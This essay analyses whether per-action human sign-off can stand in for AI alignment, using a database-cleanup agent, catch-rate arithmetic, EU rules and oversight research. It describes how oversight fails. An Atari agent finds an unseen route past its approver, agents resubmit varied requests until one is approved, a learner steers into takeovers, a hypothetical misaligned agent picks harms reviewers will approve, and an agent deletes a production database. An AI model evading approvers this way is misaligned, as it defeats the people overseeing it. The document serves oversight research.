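# When human approval of each action can substitute for AI alignment

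## The argument for human sign-off and what it assumes

A company uses an AI agent to delete duplicate and outdated records from its customer database. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending requests to other software. In trials, this agent mostly picks the right records, but it occasionally picks the record of a customer who is still buying, so the company won't let it work on the database alone. Before each deletion, the software shows the record to an employee, and it deletes the record only if the employee approves.

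The argument for human sign-off is that an agent that needs a person's consent for every action can do no more harm than the person allows, so the person's judgment can substitute for the reliability the agent lacks.

Human sign-off is now common in AI agent products. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 such products as they stood in April 2026, including the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. Fifteen had "runtime approval", in which the agent pauses for a person to decide. Wang and colleagues think manufacturers are right to ask people, because an instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves much unspecified, and even a better model would lack facts the user never gave it. They also think that having a second AI check the first would not solve the problem, because anyone who can trick one can probably trick the other.

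That is a good reason for any agent to ask for approval, whether the agent is excellent or poor. But it does not yet show that asking makes a poor agent safe, as the database company assumes.

### What alignment means in this argument

Researchers often call a system aligned if it has the goals or values its makers intended. In the argument for sign-off, a system counts as reliably aligned if its harmful-proposal rate, p, stays low across the conditions in which people use it. This rate is the share of the system's proposed actions that would do harm if carried out. If an agent proposes 1,000 deletions and 20 would destroy records the company needs, p is 2%.

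The definition of p does not include motives. The agent may pick the wrong record because it misread a date, because someone planted a hostile instruction in a document it read (an attack called prompt injection), or because the deletion serves an aim of its own. The employee sees the same request in all three cases. A system with bad aims would have a p of zero if it never acted on them.

People who worry about deceptive AI have some reason to find this definition thin, because it leaves out motives. Motives are part of what produces behaviour, and a low p measured in March is evidence about April only if whatever produced the good behaviour is still there. Motives can also affect which harms occur. Suppose that two agents each have a p of 2%, but one errs at random while the other proposes exactly those bad deletions that an employee is likely to approve. The second agent is more dangerous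 because it has a lower catch rate, or d, which is the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer rejects. The catch rate depends on both the reviewer and the system, so a reviewer who did well with last year's agent will not necessarily have the same d with this year's.

Checking for harm also differs from the test that Wang and colleagues use, which is whether an action matches the user's intent. The two tests usually give the same result, but a reviewer who checks only for intent would approve a harmful action if the user wanted it.

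### Approval and its neighbours

Under per-action approval, or sign-off, the software executes a proposed action only after a person, the reviewer, accepts it. The message that asks for the decision is a permission prompt. Several other arrangements also put a person near an agent, and people tend to call them all "human oversight". A quick way to tell them apart is to check what happens when the person doesn't respond.

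Under per-action approval, nothing happens. The agent waits.

Under plan approval, the reviewer accepts an outline of the work once, and the agent then carries it out without further approval. *Waypoint* (2026) describes a programming tool of this type. The paper also cites interviews with experienced developers, who sometimes treated the plan as a stand-in for the work. They assumed that the agent had followed it, so they had less code to review.

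In live monitoring, a person watches the agent act and can press a stop button. If that person falls asleep, the agent keeps acting. The developers in those interviews rarely monitored in practice. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating the presence of a takeover button as proof of control.

When review happens after the fact, the person can only find the action and repair its effects. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a borderline case under this heading, in which agents finish a piece of work and show it to someone before committing it. If the work stays in a draft that affects nothing else, such as a proposed code change, accepting the draft is per-action approval of one large action.

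Real products mix these forms. The same review describes agents that run on their own until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation, and then ask for approval. Many permission prompts have an "always allow" button, which turns approval of one action into permission for all similar later actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logging low-risk navigation and checking it later, but requiring confirmation before high-impact actions. Practitioners seem to do roughly this intuitively. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that they watch agents more or less closely depending on risk, trust and how much time they have.

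The argument for sign-off belongs to per-action approval in the strict sense, because only there does the person's inaction block the harm. (A reviewer who clicks "accept" without reading is another matter. The usual name for the decline in attention that comes from answering many such requests is approval fatigue.)

### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every action that could do harm reaches the reviewer before it takes effect, and the reviewer sees a true description of it.
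2. The reviewer can recognize a harmful action.
3. The reviewer has the information that the judgment needs.
4. The reviewer has the time to make it.
5. The reviewer judges independently, and does not accept an action merely because the system proposed it.
6. If a harmful action gets through anyway, someone can undo it at acceptable cost before the harm spreads.

Therefore, a less reliable system under sign-off is as safe as a more reliable system that acts alone.

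In the database company, premise 1 means that the agent has no other route to the records, and that a prompt reading "delete record 4417" does not hide a command that also deletes the customer's invoices. Premise 1 does not cover permissions that someone grants in advance. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues trace the accident to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live data during a development task.

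Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, but a lack of information and a lack of skill need different remedies. An employee who knows how to recognize an active customer may still approve a bad deletion because the evidence of activity is in a billing system that the prompt does not show. A better screen would help in that case. Another employee may have the billing data on screen and not understand it, and would need training. Premise 2 also assumes that the harm is visible in the single action.

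Time is the plainest of the six, and independence needs more explanation. Suppose the employee has watched the agent get 300 records right in a row and accepts the next one for that reason alone. The employee may well be right, but the acceptance adds nothing to what the agent had already concluded. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it.

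The catch rate depends on the first five premises together, since even an expert with plenty of time catches nothing if the description is false. The sixth premise limits the harm from what the reviewer misses. The share of proposals that are both harmful and approved is p(1−d), and the conclusion holds if that share is no higher than the better system's p and the harms are no worse. People usually state the premises without numbers, so "can recognize" might mean nine times in ten or six times in ten, and the conclusion may hold at only one of those rates.

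### Substitute or added safeguard

The conclusion treats sign-off as a substitute for alignment. The company tolerates a higher p because the reviewer is there. Sign-off can also be an added safeguard, when a company would have let the system act alone but adds a reviewer to reduce the remaining risk. The two arrangements look the same on screen, but if the reviewer fails, the harm rate rises to a level the company had already judged tolerable when sign-off was an added safeguard, and to one it had judged intolerable when sign-off was a substitute.

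The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. In May 2026 it issued its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment list for institutions that automate decisions about people. The checklist describes human oversight as no substitute for sound design. Under it, if a system needs frequent intervention to avoid harmful outcomes, the institution should keep the system out of production until it has dealt with the risks. The checklist is guidance with no legal force of its own, but the company would fail it if the database agent often went wrong.

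Defenders of substitution can fairly reply that organisations let trainees do real work under supervision long before trusting them alone, and don't treat the need for supervision as a flaw in the trainee. Banning the same arrangement for software would also rule out cases in which supervision works. Critics suspect that it mostly doesn't work, and that the reviewer's real function is to make an imperfect system look acceptable. The two sides would have to argue about the premises of the defenders' case.

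### Two existing lists of conditions

Research on what a human overseer needs has seldom focused on approval of each action. The most careful account is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). It treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and defines an overseer as effective if and only if the person meets four conditions.

- *Causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores by default.
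- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions might have the other three and use them to make the outcomes worse.

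On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and use "effective" to mean effective enough for the setting. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines the same four conditions as targets for an attacker, who might threaten an overseer or get hired as one.

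The argument for sign-off leaves out some items on this list. It doesn't mention causal power, presumably because the gate seems to supply it, since nothing is deleted until the reviewer clicks. But a reviewer who is formally allowed to refuse may not feel free to do so. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes the overseer's authority among the things that organisations wrongly take for granted, and points out that people hold back from overriding a system for fear that it will later prove right. The argument also leaves out intentions. An employee whose manager counts deletions per hour has a reason to approve a deletion whatever the record on the screen shows. Sterz and colleagues discuss a similar conflict, in which a hiring manager has to guard against unfairness but also invite only the best candidates.

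The other list is law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the regulation that the Union adopted in 2024, deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that people use in hiring, education or the courts. Under its fourth paragraph, the provider must deliver the system in such a way that overseers are able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation;
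- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- (e) intervene, or halt the system in a safe state.

| The argument for sign-off | Sterz and colleagues | Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every action arrives, truly described | Causal power; epistemic access | (d) and (e) give the power to refuse or stop, but no action has to wait |
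| 2. Reviewer recognizes harm | Epistemic access | (a), (c) |
| 3. Reviewer has the information | Epistemic access | (a), (c), with no mention of the system's input |
| 4. Reviewer has the time | No separate condition; time pressure weakens epistemic access and causal power | No mention |
| 5. Reviewer judges independently | Mainly epistemic access and self-control | (b), awareness only |
| 6. Someone can undo the harm | Causal power, where undoing is an option | (d), (e) in part |
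| Unstated: reviewer wants to prevent harm | Fitting intentions | Little direct equivalent |

The largest difference is in the first row. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, so a system that acts immediately while an operator watches can satisfy it. Only the fifth paragraph comes close to requiring sign-off. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a name, and forbids the user to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum when the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

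The second paragraph directs oversight in particular at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so it describes oversight as an added safeguard. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that the Act divides oversight duties unevenly. The provider must build in or specify the means of oversight. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to the task but, on their reading, has no clear duty to implement the provider's measures.

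The wording of the fourth paragraph has not changed since Sterz and colleagues analysed it in 2024. The European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, marks no amendment. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026), postpones the high-risk rules, including Article 14, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Even after those dates, an agent that tidies a customer database would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 leaves the company to decide what its reviewer sees and for how long.

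## How many harmful actions a reviewer must catch

The database company could buy a better agent instead of paying an employee to approve deletions. Suppose its current agent proposes a harmful deletion once in 1,000 actions, and a more expensive agent does so once in 100,000. The current agent with the employee's review is as safe as the expensive agent acting alone only if the employee rejects enough of the harmful deletions.

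The reviewer lets through a share 1−d of the harmful proposals, which leaves a residual harm rate of p(1−d). If the better system has a harmful-proposal rate of q, sign-off matches it when

p(1−d) ≤ q, or equivalently d ≥ 1 − q/p.

With p at 1 in 1,000 and q at 1 in 100,000, q/p is 0.01, so the employee must catch 99% of the harmful deletions. The required catch rate depends only on this ratio, so it stays at 99% if both agents improve tenfold. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions can make up for an agent twice as harmful as the alternative, but an agent ten times as harmful requires a catch rate of 90%, and one a thousand times as harmful requires 99.9%.

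Catch rates of 90% and 99% both sound very good, but the harm comes from the misses, and the first reviewer misses ten times as many as the second. Over 1,000 actions, the chance that at least one harmful action gets approved is 1 − (1 − p(1−d))^1000. For the cheap agent this gives:

| Catch rate d | Residual harm rate | Chance of at least one approved harm in 1,000 actions | Actions until that chance reaches 50% |
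|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 700 |
| 15% | 1 in 1,180 | 57% | about 800 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | about 6,900 |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | about 69,000 |

The last two columns assume that harmful proposals arrive independently. If they cluster, for instance because the agent misreads a date format and gets forty records wrong in an afternoon, the average number of approved harms stays the same, but the chance of approving at least one is lower. The arithmetic also counts every harm as equally bad, which is rarely true.

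The 15% figure is close to a measured rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts, and only 13.6% rejected it. At that rate, human approval can make up for an agent about 16% more harmful than the alternative. People guarding their own data might do better, since the testers had nothing of their own at stake. The result also comes from the maker of Claude Code, which was arguing for replacing human approval with a classifier. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, which is a higher rate but still far below 99%.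 This is only a rough stand-in for d, because not all of those actions would have done harm. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

### Finding out the catch rate

A company can measure its reviewer by planting known faults among the AI's proposals and counting how many the reviewer rejects. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, recommends doing this periodically. It also suggests comparing how often the reviewer overrides the AI with how often the AI is known to be wrong. A reviewer who never overrides an AI that makes errors isn't reviewing its proposals.

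To be 95% confident that the employee's catch rate, d, is at least 99%, the company has to plant about 300 harmful deletions and see the employee reject every one. A reviewer who catches 99% would catch 299 in a row about one time in twenty. If 1 in 1,000 of the agent's own deletions were harmful, the company would need about 300,000 of them to get the same number of harmful ones without planting any. Planting is quicker but probably overestimates d, since people catch a smaller share of harmful actions when those actions are rare.

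It is easier to assume a reviewer's success rate than to measure it, but the results can depend heavily on the assumption. In *READY or Not* (2026), an agent handles some cases alone and passes the rest to a person, who is assumed to succeed 90% of the time. Lowering that rate to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, no policy that let the agent decide any case alone got above 77.5% reliability, and 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to the person. The agent's error rate is also a poor guide to how many cases need review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two systems from *READY or Not* whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other of 29.6%.

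### When the agent asks again

After a rejection, the agent may try again. If the employee judges a harmful proposal afresh each time and catches it with probability d, the chance of rejecting it k times in a row is d^k. At d = 90%, the chance of five rejections in a row is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the proposal has a 41% chance of passing at least once. To have a 99% chance of rejecting all five attempts, the employee would need a catch rate of 99.8% on each.

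A reviewer who refused to let the agent delete record 4417 an hour ago will probably refuse again, and the software can reject an identical request automatically. The calculation applies when a new attempt gets a new judgment, either because the agent has chosen another command or because a different reviewer has taken over the shift. It can understate the danger if the agent learns from each rejection, because the agent is then searching for a request the reviewer will accept rather than trying requests at random.

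One remedy is to limit the agent's attempts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI classifier that approves or blocks risky actions in place of a person. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a human takes over.

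In Anthropic's own tests, the AI approver missed 17% of harmful actions. If it judged each attempt independently, three attempts would get a harmful action through 43% of the time, and twenty attempts spread over a session would almost always succeed. The real danger is probably smaller. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it, and it would tend to repeat that error on the same request. The cap is therefore most useful against an agent that keeps varying its request.

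### The cost of wrong rejections

A reviewer can catch 100% of harmful actions by rejecting everything, so judging a reviewer also requires w, the share of harmless proposals the reviewer rejects. Yan's participants let through 94.1% of the actions the task required, so their w was about 6%.

If the company's employee performed like them, reviewing 1,000 deletions by the cheap agent would stop 0.6 harmful deletions and wrongly reject 59 others, or roughly 100 wrong rejections for each harm prevented. Even before counting the employee's wages, the review is worthwhile only if a harmful deletion does at least 100 times as much damage as a wrong rejection. Losing a customer may well be that much worse than leaving a duplicate in place, but if the agent corrected spelling in internal memos, a bad correction wouldn't be that much worse than a wrongly rejected one.

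Lowering w usually lowers d as well. Anthropic's AI approver starts with a fast filter instructed to block when in doubt. On its own, the filter missed 6.6% of a set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged, which cuts wrong blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Anthropic therefore accepted a catch rate about ten points lower to spare its users about 80 needless interruptions per 1,000 actions that reach the filter. The miss rates come from only 52 examples. Anthropic advises against using the approver to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

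An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found considerably more misses than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the AI approver never saw some file edits. Those unseen edits violate the argument's first premise. If only a share g of harmful actions reaches the reviewer, the effective catch rate is g × d. Even a flawless reviewer who sees 95% of the harmful actions catches only 95% of them, which is not enough in the database example.

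### What a veto cannot do

When the employee rejects a deletion, the record stays where it is, which is usually fine. But the agent can also do harm by failing to propose a deletion, for example when a customer has asked the company to erase all their data, as the law may entitle them to. The employee then sees no permission prompt and has nothing to reject. If such omissions do harm at a rate o, the total is p(1−d) + o, and no catch rate reduces o. The more expensive agent may well be better at noticing what needs doing, in which case even a perfect reviewer would not make the cheaper agent as safe.

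Rejecting an action can also cause harm. Suppose the agent has moved half the customer table to a new format and proposes a bad next step. If the employee only rejects it, the table stays split between two formats. Someone has to supply the right step, which usually takes more knowledge than spotting a wrong one.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, studied an arrangement in which the person does supply it. A human sat at the wheel of a driving simulator while a program learned to drive, and took over when a crash seemed likely. This is live monitoring, but the proof that comes with the experiment is instructive for sign-off as well. It bounds the cumulative probability of failure, V, by

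V ≤ [ε + κ + γε²K′/(1−γ)] / (1−γ).

Here κ limits how often the person fails to step in when the program is about to do something unsafe, so it corresponds to the reviewer's misses. The new term, ε, limits how often the person's own action is unsafe. γ is a discount factor that gives later failures less weight, and K′ grows with the range of actions the person tolerates. A reviewer who only vetoes needs a small κ, while one who also supplies the alternative also needs a small ε, and so must be good at the task itself.

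In the experiment, the supervised program had about 30 collisions during training, against 2,768 for the strongest unsupervised competitor. Much of that gap arises because the supervised program trained for 30,000 steps and the competitor for a million. The supervised program had 1.0 collisions per 1,000 steps, compared with 2.8 for the competitor, and the person was driving for more than a quarter of the supervised steps. An unsupervised learner presumably collides most often early in training, so comparing only the first 30,000 steps would show a larger advantage for human supervision.

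Li and colleagues also tested their method without the part that discouraged the program from needing help. The program then drove straight for the edge of the road, because a takeover brought it closer to what it was learning to value. The supervision had raised the harmful-proposal rate p, but the formula for d assumes that p is a fixed property of the agent.

### The Atari experiment

The early experiment closest to sign-off used video games. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted a program to learn by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards) without ever making a catastrophic error. Such a program can't do this on its own, because it learns that an action is disastrous by trying it or something similar. They therefore had a person look at the screen and check each move the program proposed before it reached the game. If the move was catastrophic, the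 person replaced it with a safe one, and the program received a penalty.

The human phase lasted about 4.5 hours. Two of the authors watched the game, which was slowed down so that a person could keep up. They then trained an image classifier to imitate the recorded decisions. The classifier approved or blocked moves for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. They set its threshold to favor blocking harmless moves over allowing catastrophic ones.

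The researchers chose an outcome to forbid in each Atari game, since nothing in these games is a real catastrophe. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, the bird must not die on the first level. Programs without oversight broke each rule more than ten thousand times.

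Under oversight, the programs caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The AI approver for Pong also stopped every attempt by programs it had not been trained on, including one that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which would correspond to a catch rate of 98% if the program had kept proposing fatal moves at the old rate. The lower rate still amounts to about 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

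An earlier version of the Road Runner approver lasted 16 million frames before the agent got around it. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment on the first level, which let it replay the easy part. The approver blocked the usual way of doing this, but the agent eventually learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The approver let this pass, presumably because it had seen little like it in training. The death rate climbed almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the approver, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. This is the worse form of the resubmission problem, in which an agent keeps trying variations until one works and then repeats it.

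Saunders and colleagues also tested whether penalties alone would prevent catastrophes, by letting programs take catastrophic moves and punishing them heavily. The catastrophes became rare but never stopped. In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting. A program that had avoided the bottom of the screen for a long time gradually lost what it had learned about that area, and its probability of making the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A system that keeps learning therefore still needs its harmful actions blocked before they take effect.

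### Catastrophes that someone can avert at the last moment

The reviewer's job was easier because all three forbidden outcomes were "locally avoidable", meaning that a different move just before the catastrophe would avert it. The Pong paddle can always turn back at the edge of the forbidden zone, so the safe substitute was "up". Losing a point in Pong often can't be avoided this way, because by the time the ball is about to pass the paddle, it is too far away to reach. The decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier, and a reviewer who judges one move at a time would have to see the loss coming then, which takes skill at the game.

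*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests this with a puck that has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The puck can brake from top speed to a standstill in a single step in one version, but needs about a dozen steps in the other. The 2017 scheme, adapted to this task, kept the puck out of the forbidden area with strong brakes but failed with weak ones, although its approver had learned from the same kind of labels. With weak brakes, by the time the approver could detect the danger, no single action would have helped.

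Xu and colleagues' own method uses a learned model of the environment to simulate the program's next several steps, and intervenes if the simulated path ends in a catastrophe. With this addition, the puck almost never entered the forbidden area in either version. The method needs a good enough model and has to look far enough ahead, and they acknowledge that choosing how far takes some understanding of the task. A human reviewing database deletions would also need a good enough model of the system and a long enough view of what comes next, and a permission prompt about one record doesn't provide either.

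### Why a safer agent takes longer to supervise

The Atari researchers gave a simple formula for the human labor that it takes to train an AI approver:

total time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds for each observation, the program attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the approver needed 120 examples of catastrophes. At those rates, collecting the examples takes a little over four hours. But once the program had learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the rate had been that low from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of watching around the clock. Saunders and colleagues remark that this is a huge amount of labor for such a simple concept.

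The middle term of the formula is 1/p. In the database company, finding 120 examples of harmful deletions from the cheap agent would mean reviewing 120,000 proposals, which would take about 170 hours at five seconds each. Finding as many from the expensive agent would take a hundred times as long, or roughly eight years of full-time work. Yet the company would more readily trust this better agent with a less attentive reviewer or an AI approver.

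Researchers have found ways to shorten the wait, mostly by making catastrophes more common. The Space Invaders program learned to hide to the left of the leftmost barrier. The researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours to see it shoot at the other barriers, so they started some games with the player in the middle or on the right. Xu and colleagues started some episodes close to the obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it, so that the program wouldn't learn to avoid it too soon. They finished the human labeling in three to five hours per task. These methods make sense in a simulator, and a company could use them on a copy of its database, but it can hardly encourage a live agent to keep proposing bad deletions.

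An agent could instead ask the person only when the situation is unfamiliar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when this can be safe. In each round, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's overall safety is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. The table at the start of this section uses the same calculation, in which 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is 0.37, leaving a 63% chance of harm. The paper assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. Its general result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is still nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

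However, if the mentor's decision rule belongs to a class simple enough to learn in ordinary settings without catastrophes, the agent's rate of questions and its extra risk compared with the mentor can both shrink toward zero. In the algorithm from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), which rests on the same idea, the agent acts alone when its situation is close to one it has asked about and asks otherwise. The company would have to find out whether the employee's sense of which customers are still active is that simple. In both papers, the mentor also supplies an action rather than only a veto.

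Later work has reduced the human share much further, though usually with a different measure of success. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A learned supervisor decided when to correct the arm, and human intervention fell to 0.77%, compared with 54% under an earlier method that relied on an operator. Success here meant completing the task, which the arm did in about 90% of attempts. A person kept an emergency override throughout.

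In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would let an agent share a piece of personal data. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it was confident. These figures measure agreement with the user, not how often the model catches harm. Many of the 205 participants had granted too much or too little access, so a model that imitated their decisions perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

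In the test with 1,053 planted commands, Anthropic's AI approver blocked 89%, far more than the people did. By the formula, that catch rate makes up for using an agent about nine times as harmful as the alternative, but the database company's cheap agent is a hundred times as harmful.

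## Whether reviewers can recognize harmful actions

Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so closer reading would probably have helped them. But closer reading doesn't help a reviewer who carefully reads the request, with the whole file open, and still can't tell that the action will do harm.

### How visible the harm is

Some harms are obvious from the request. If the database agent proposes to delete the entire customer table, any employee will refuse. Other harms take expertise to see. Suppose the company has set up its database so that deleting a customer also deletes the customer's invoices. The table definition on the screen shows this setting as ON DELETE CASCADE, a phrase that would make a database administrator stop but that a salesperson would not understand.

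Some actions also have effects that nobody can judge in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that a human overseer could not have predicted how good it was. A grandmaster with a veto over AlphaGo's moves would presumably have rejected it, and might also approve a bad move that was just as hard to evaluate. In Go, the result of the game soon helps show whether a move was good, but a company that lets an agent redesign its prices may wait a year for the result and may still be unable to interpret it.

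### Experienced reviewers catch some errors

A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some of the better evidence that trained people can recognize a machine's mistakes. Call workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Starting in August 2016, a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from official records about the family. If the predicted chance that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's consent to drop the case.

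A software fault then gave the program wrong inputs for some families, often a zero where the records held something else. As a result, workers saw wrong scores in real abuse cases, which no ethics board would allow researchers to arrange. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked because of a calculation error. They therefore overrode 43% of the false flags, although each override took extra effort. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the rest. Home visits supported these decisions, as social workers opened a case for more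 than half of the underrated families they visited in that range, compared with 15% of the others. The workers still took the program into account, investigating 71% of the families who belonged in the mandatory group after its launch, up from 58% before.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could hear the call and look up the correct records themselves. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed, and the paper doesn't establish whether people hired later would do as well. Even under these good conditions, a catch rate of 43% would make up for using a more harmful system only if that system were less than twice as harmful as the alternative. The comparison is rough because a false flag is a milder error than a lost customer database or a missed case of abuse. The workers also had to consider things the score left out, such as how many investigations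 the county could afford, which makes the comparison less exact.

The study also separates questions whose answers can be known now, such as whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, from forecasts, such as which children are at risk. People are less reliable at forecasts, and statistical models tend to do better than they do. The database employee has to judge both whether two records describe the same person, which is a matter of fact, and whether a customer who last ordered fourteen months ago will order again, which is a forecast. The agent may well be better than the employee at the forecast.

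### An agent that does what its overseer would approve

In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the *approval-directed agent*. Before each action, it estimates how highly its overseer would rate each option if the overseer thought about it at length, and it takes the option with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead picks whatever best serves its goal, whether or not anyone would approve.

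When a person must sign off on each action, the agent can propose anything and the person can veto it. An approval-directed agent predicts whether the person would approve of an action and acts on that prediction. Both arrangements have the same limit on performance, which Christiano describes as the minimum of the agent's ability and the overseer's, because an action goes ahead only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer. For example, an approval-directed chess program overseen by a mediocre player would pass over a winning sacrifice that the player would call a mistake.

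Christiano accepted this loss because he expected the errors to be mild. If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, the agent does superficial work and someone soon notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to conceal the problem. The main objection is that an agent that searches widely enough for highly rated actions will find some that the overseer rates highly by mistake. The ceiling limits the agent's usefulness, but it doesn't prevent harmful actions that look good to both the agent and the overseer. Christiano's answer was to keep the overseer smarter than the agent by giving it AI assistants that improve as the agent does.

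He also noticed that crude ratings can fail to discourage disastrous risks. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives the best option a 1 and everything else a 0, the agent will cross, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best option. It would turn around if a collapse scored far below a needless detour. A yes-or-no permission prompt is as crude as the 1-or-0 scale, so an agent that learned only from those answers would have no reason to avoid a ruinous deletion more carefully than an embarrassing one.

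### Accepting on trust or refusing

Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that no human can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or can refuse whatever is incomprehensible and permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do.

An employee who can't follow a proposal can approve it on trust or refuse it. Approving a harmful proposal on trust lowers the catch rate just as much as if the proposal had never reached the employee. Refusing every proposal that is hard to follow keeps the catch rate high but leads to more wrong rejections. The company may lose a lot from those rejections, since a proposal that nobody there understands may also be one that nobody there could have come up with. Competitors that approve such proposals will benefit first,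 so the company will feel some pressure to approve them too.

Instead of approving or rejecting an action they don't understand, reviewers can ask the agent to explain it, which helps if they can check the explanation. An explanation they can't check may mislead them, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can make it easier for an agent in training to win approval it doesn't deserve. Reviewers can also ask for a small-scale trial, but this reveals only harms that appear quickly and at that scale. Often the best request is for a version they can follow, even if it works slightly less well. A coding agent can usually write a simpler program without losing much performance, but a simpler version of an accelerator or a Go move may lack what made the original good.

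### When checking is easier than producing

The choice is easier when a person can check work that they could not have produced. Finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to a given product can take years of computing, but anyone with a computer can confirm the answer in a moment. Similarly, if a mathematical proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the author's skill or honesty. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem matches the one in the paper, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

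Suppose an AI company wants to publish 700 mathematics manuscripts by a new model, and 300 of them come with proof code that a computer can check. A proof checker rejects any step that depends on a slip such as a wrong sign, which a human expert can easily miss.

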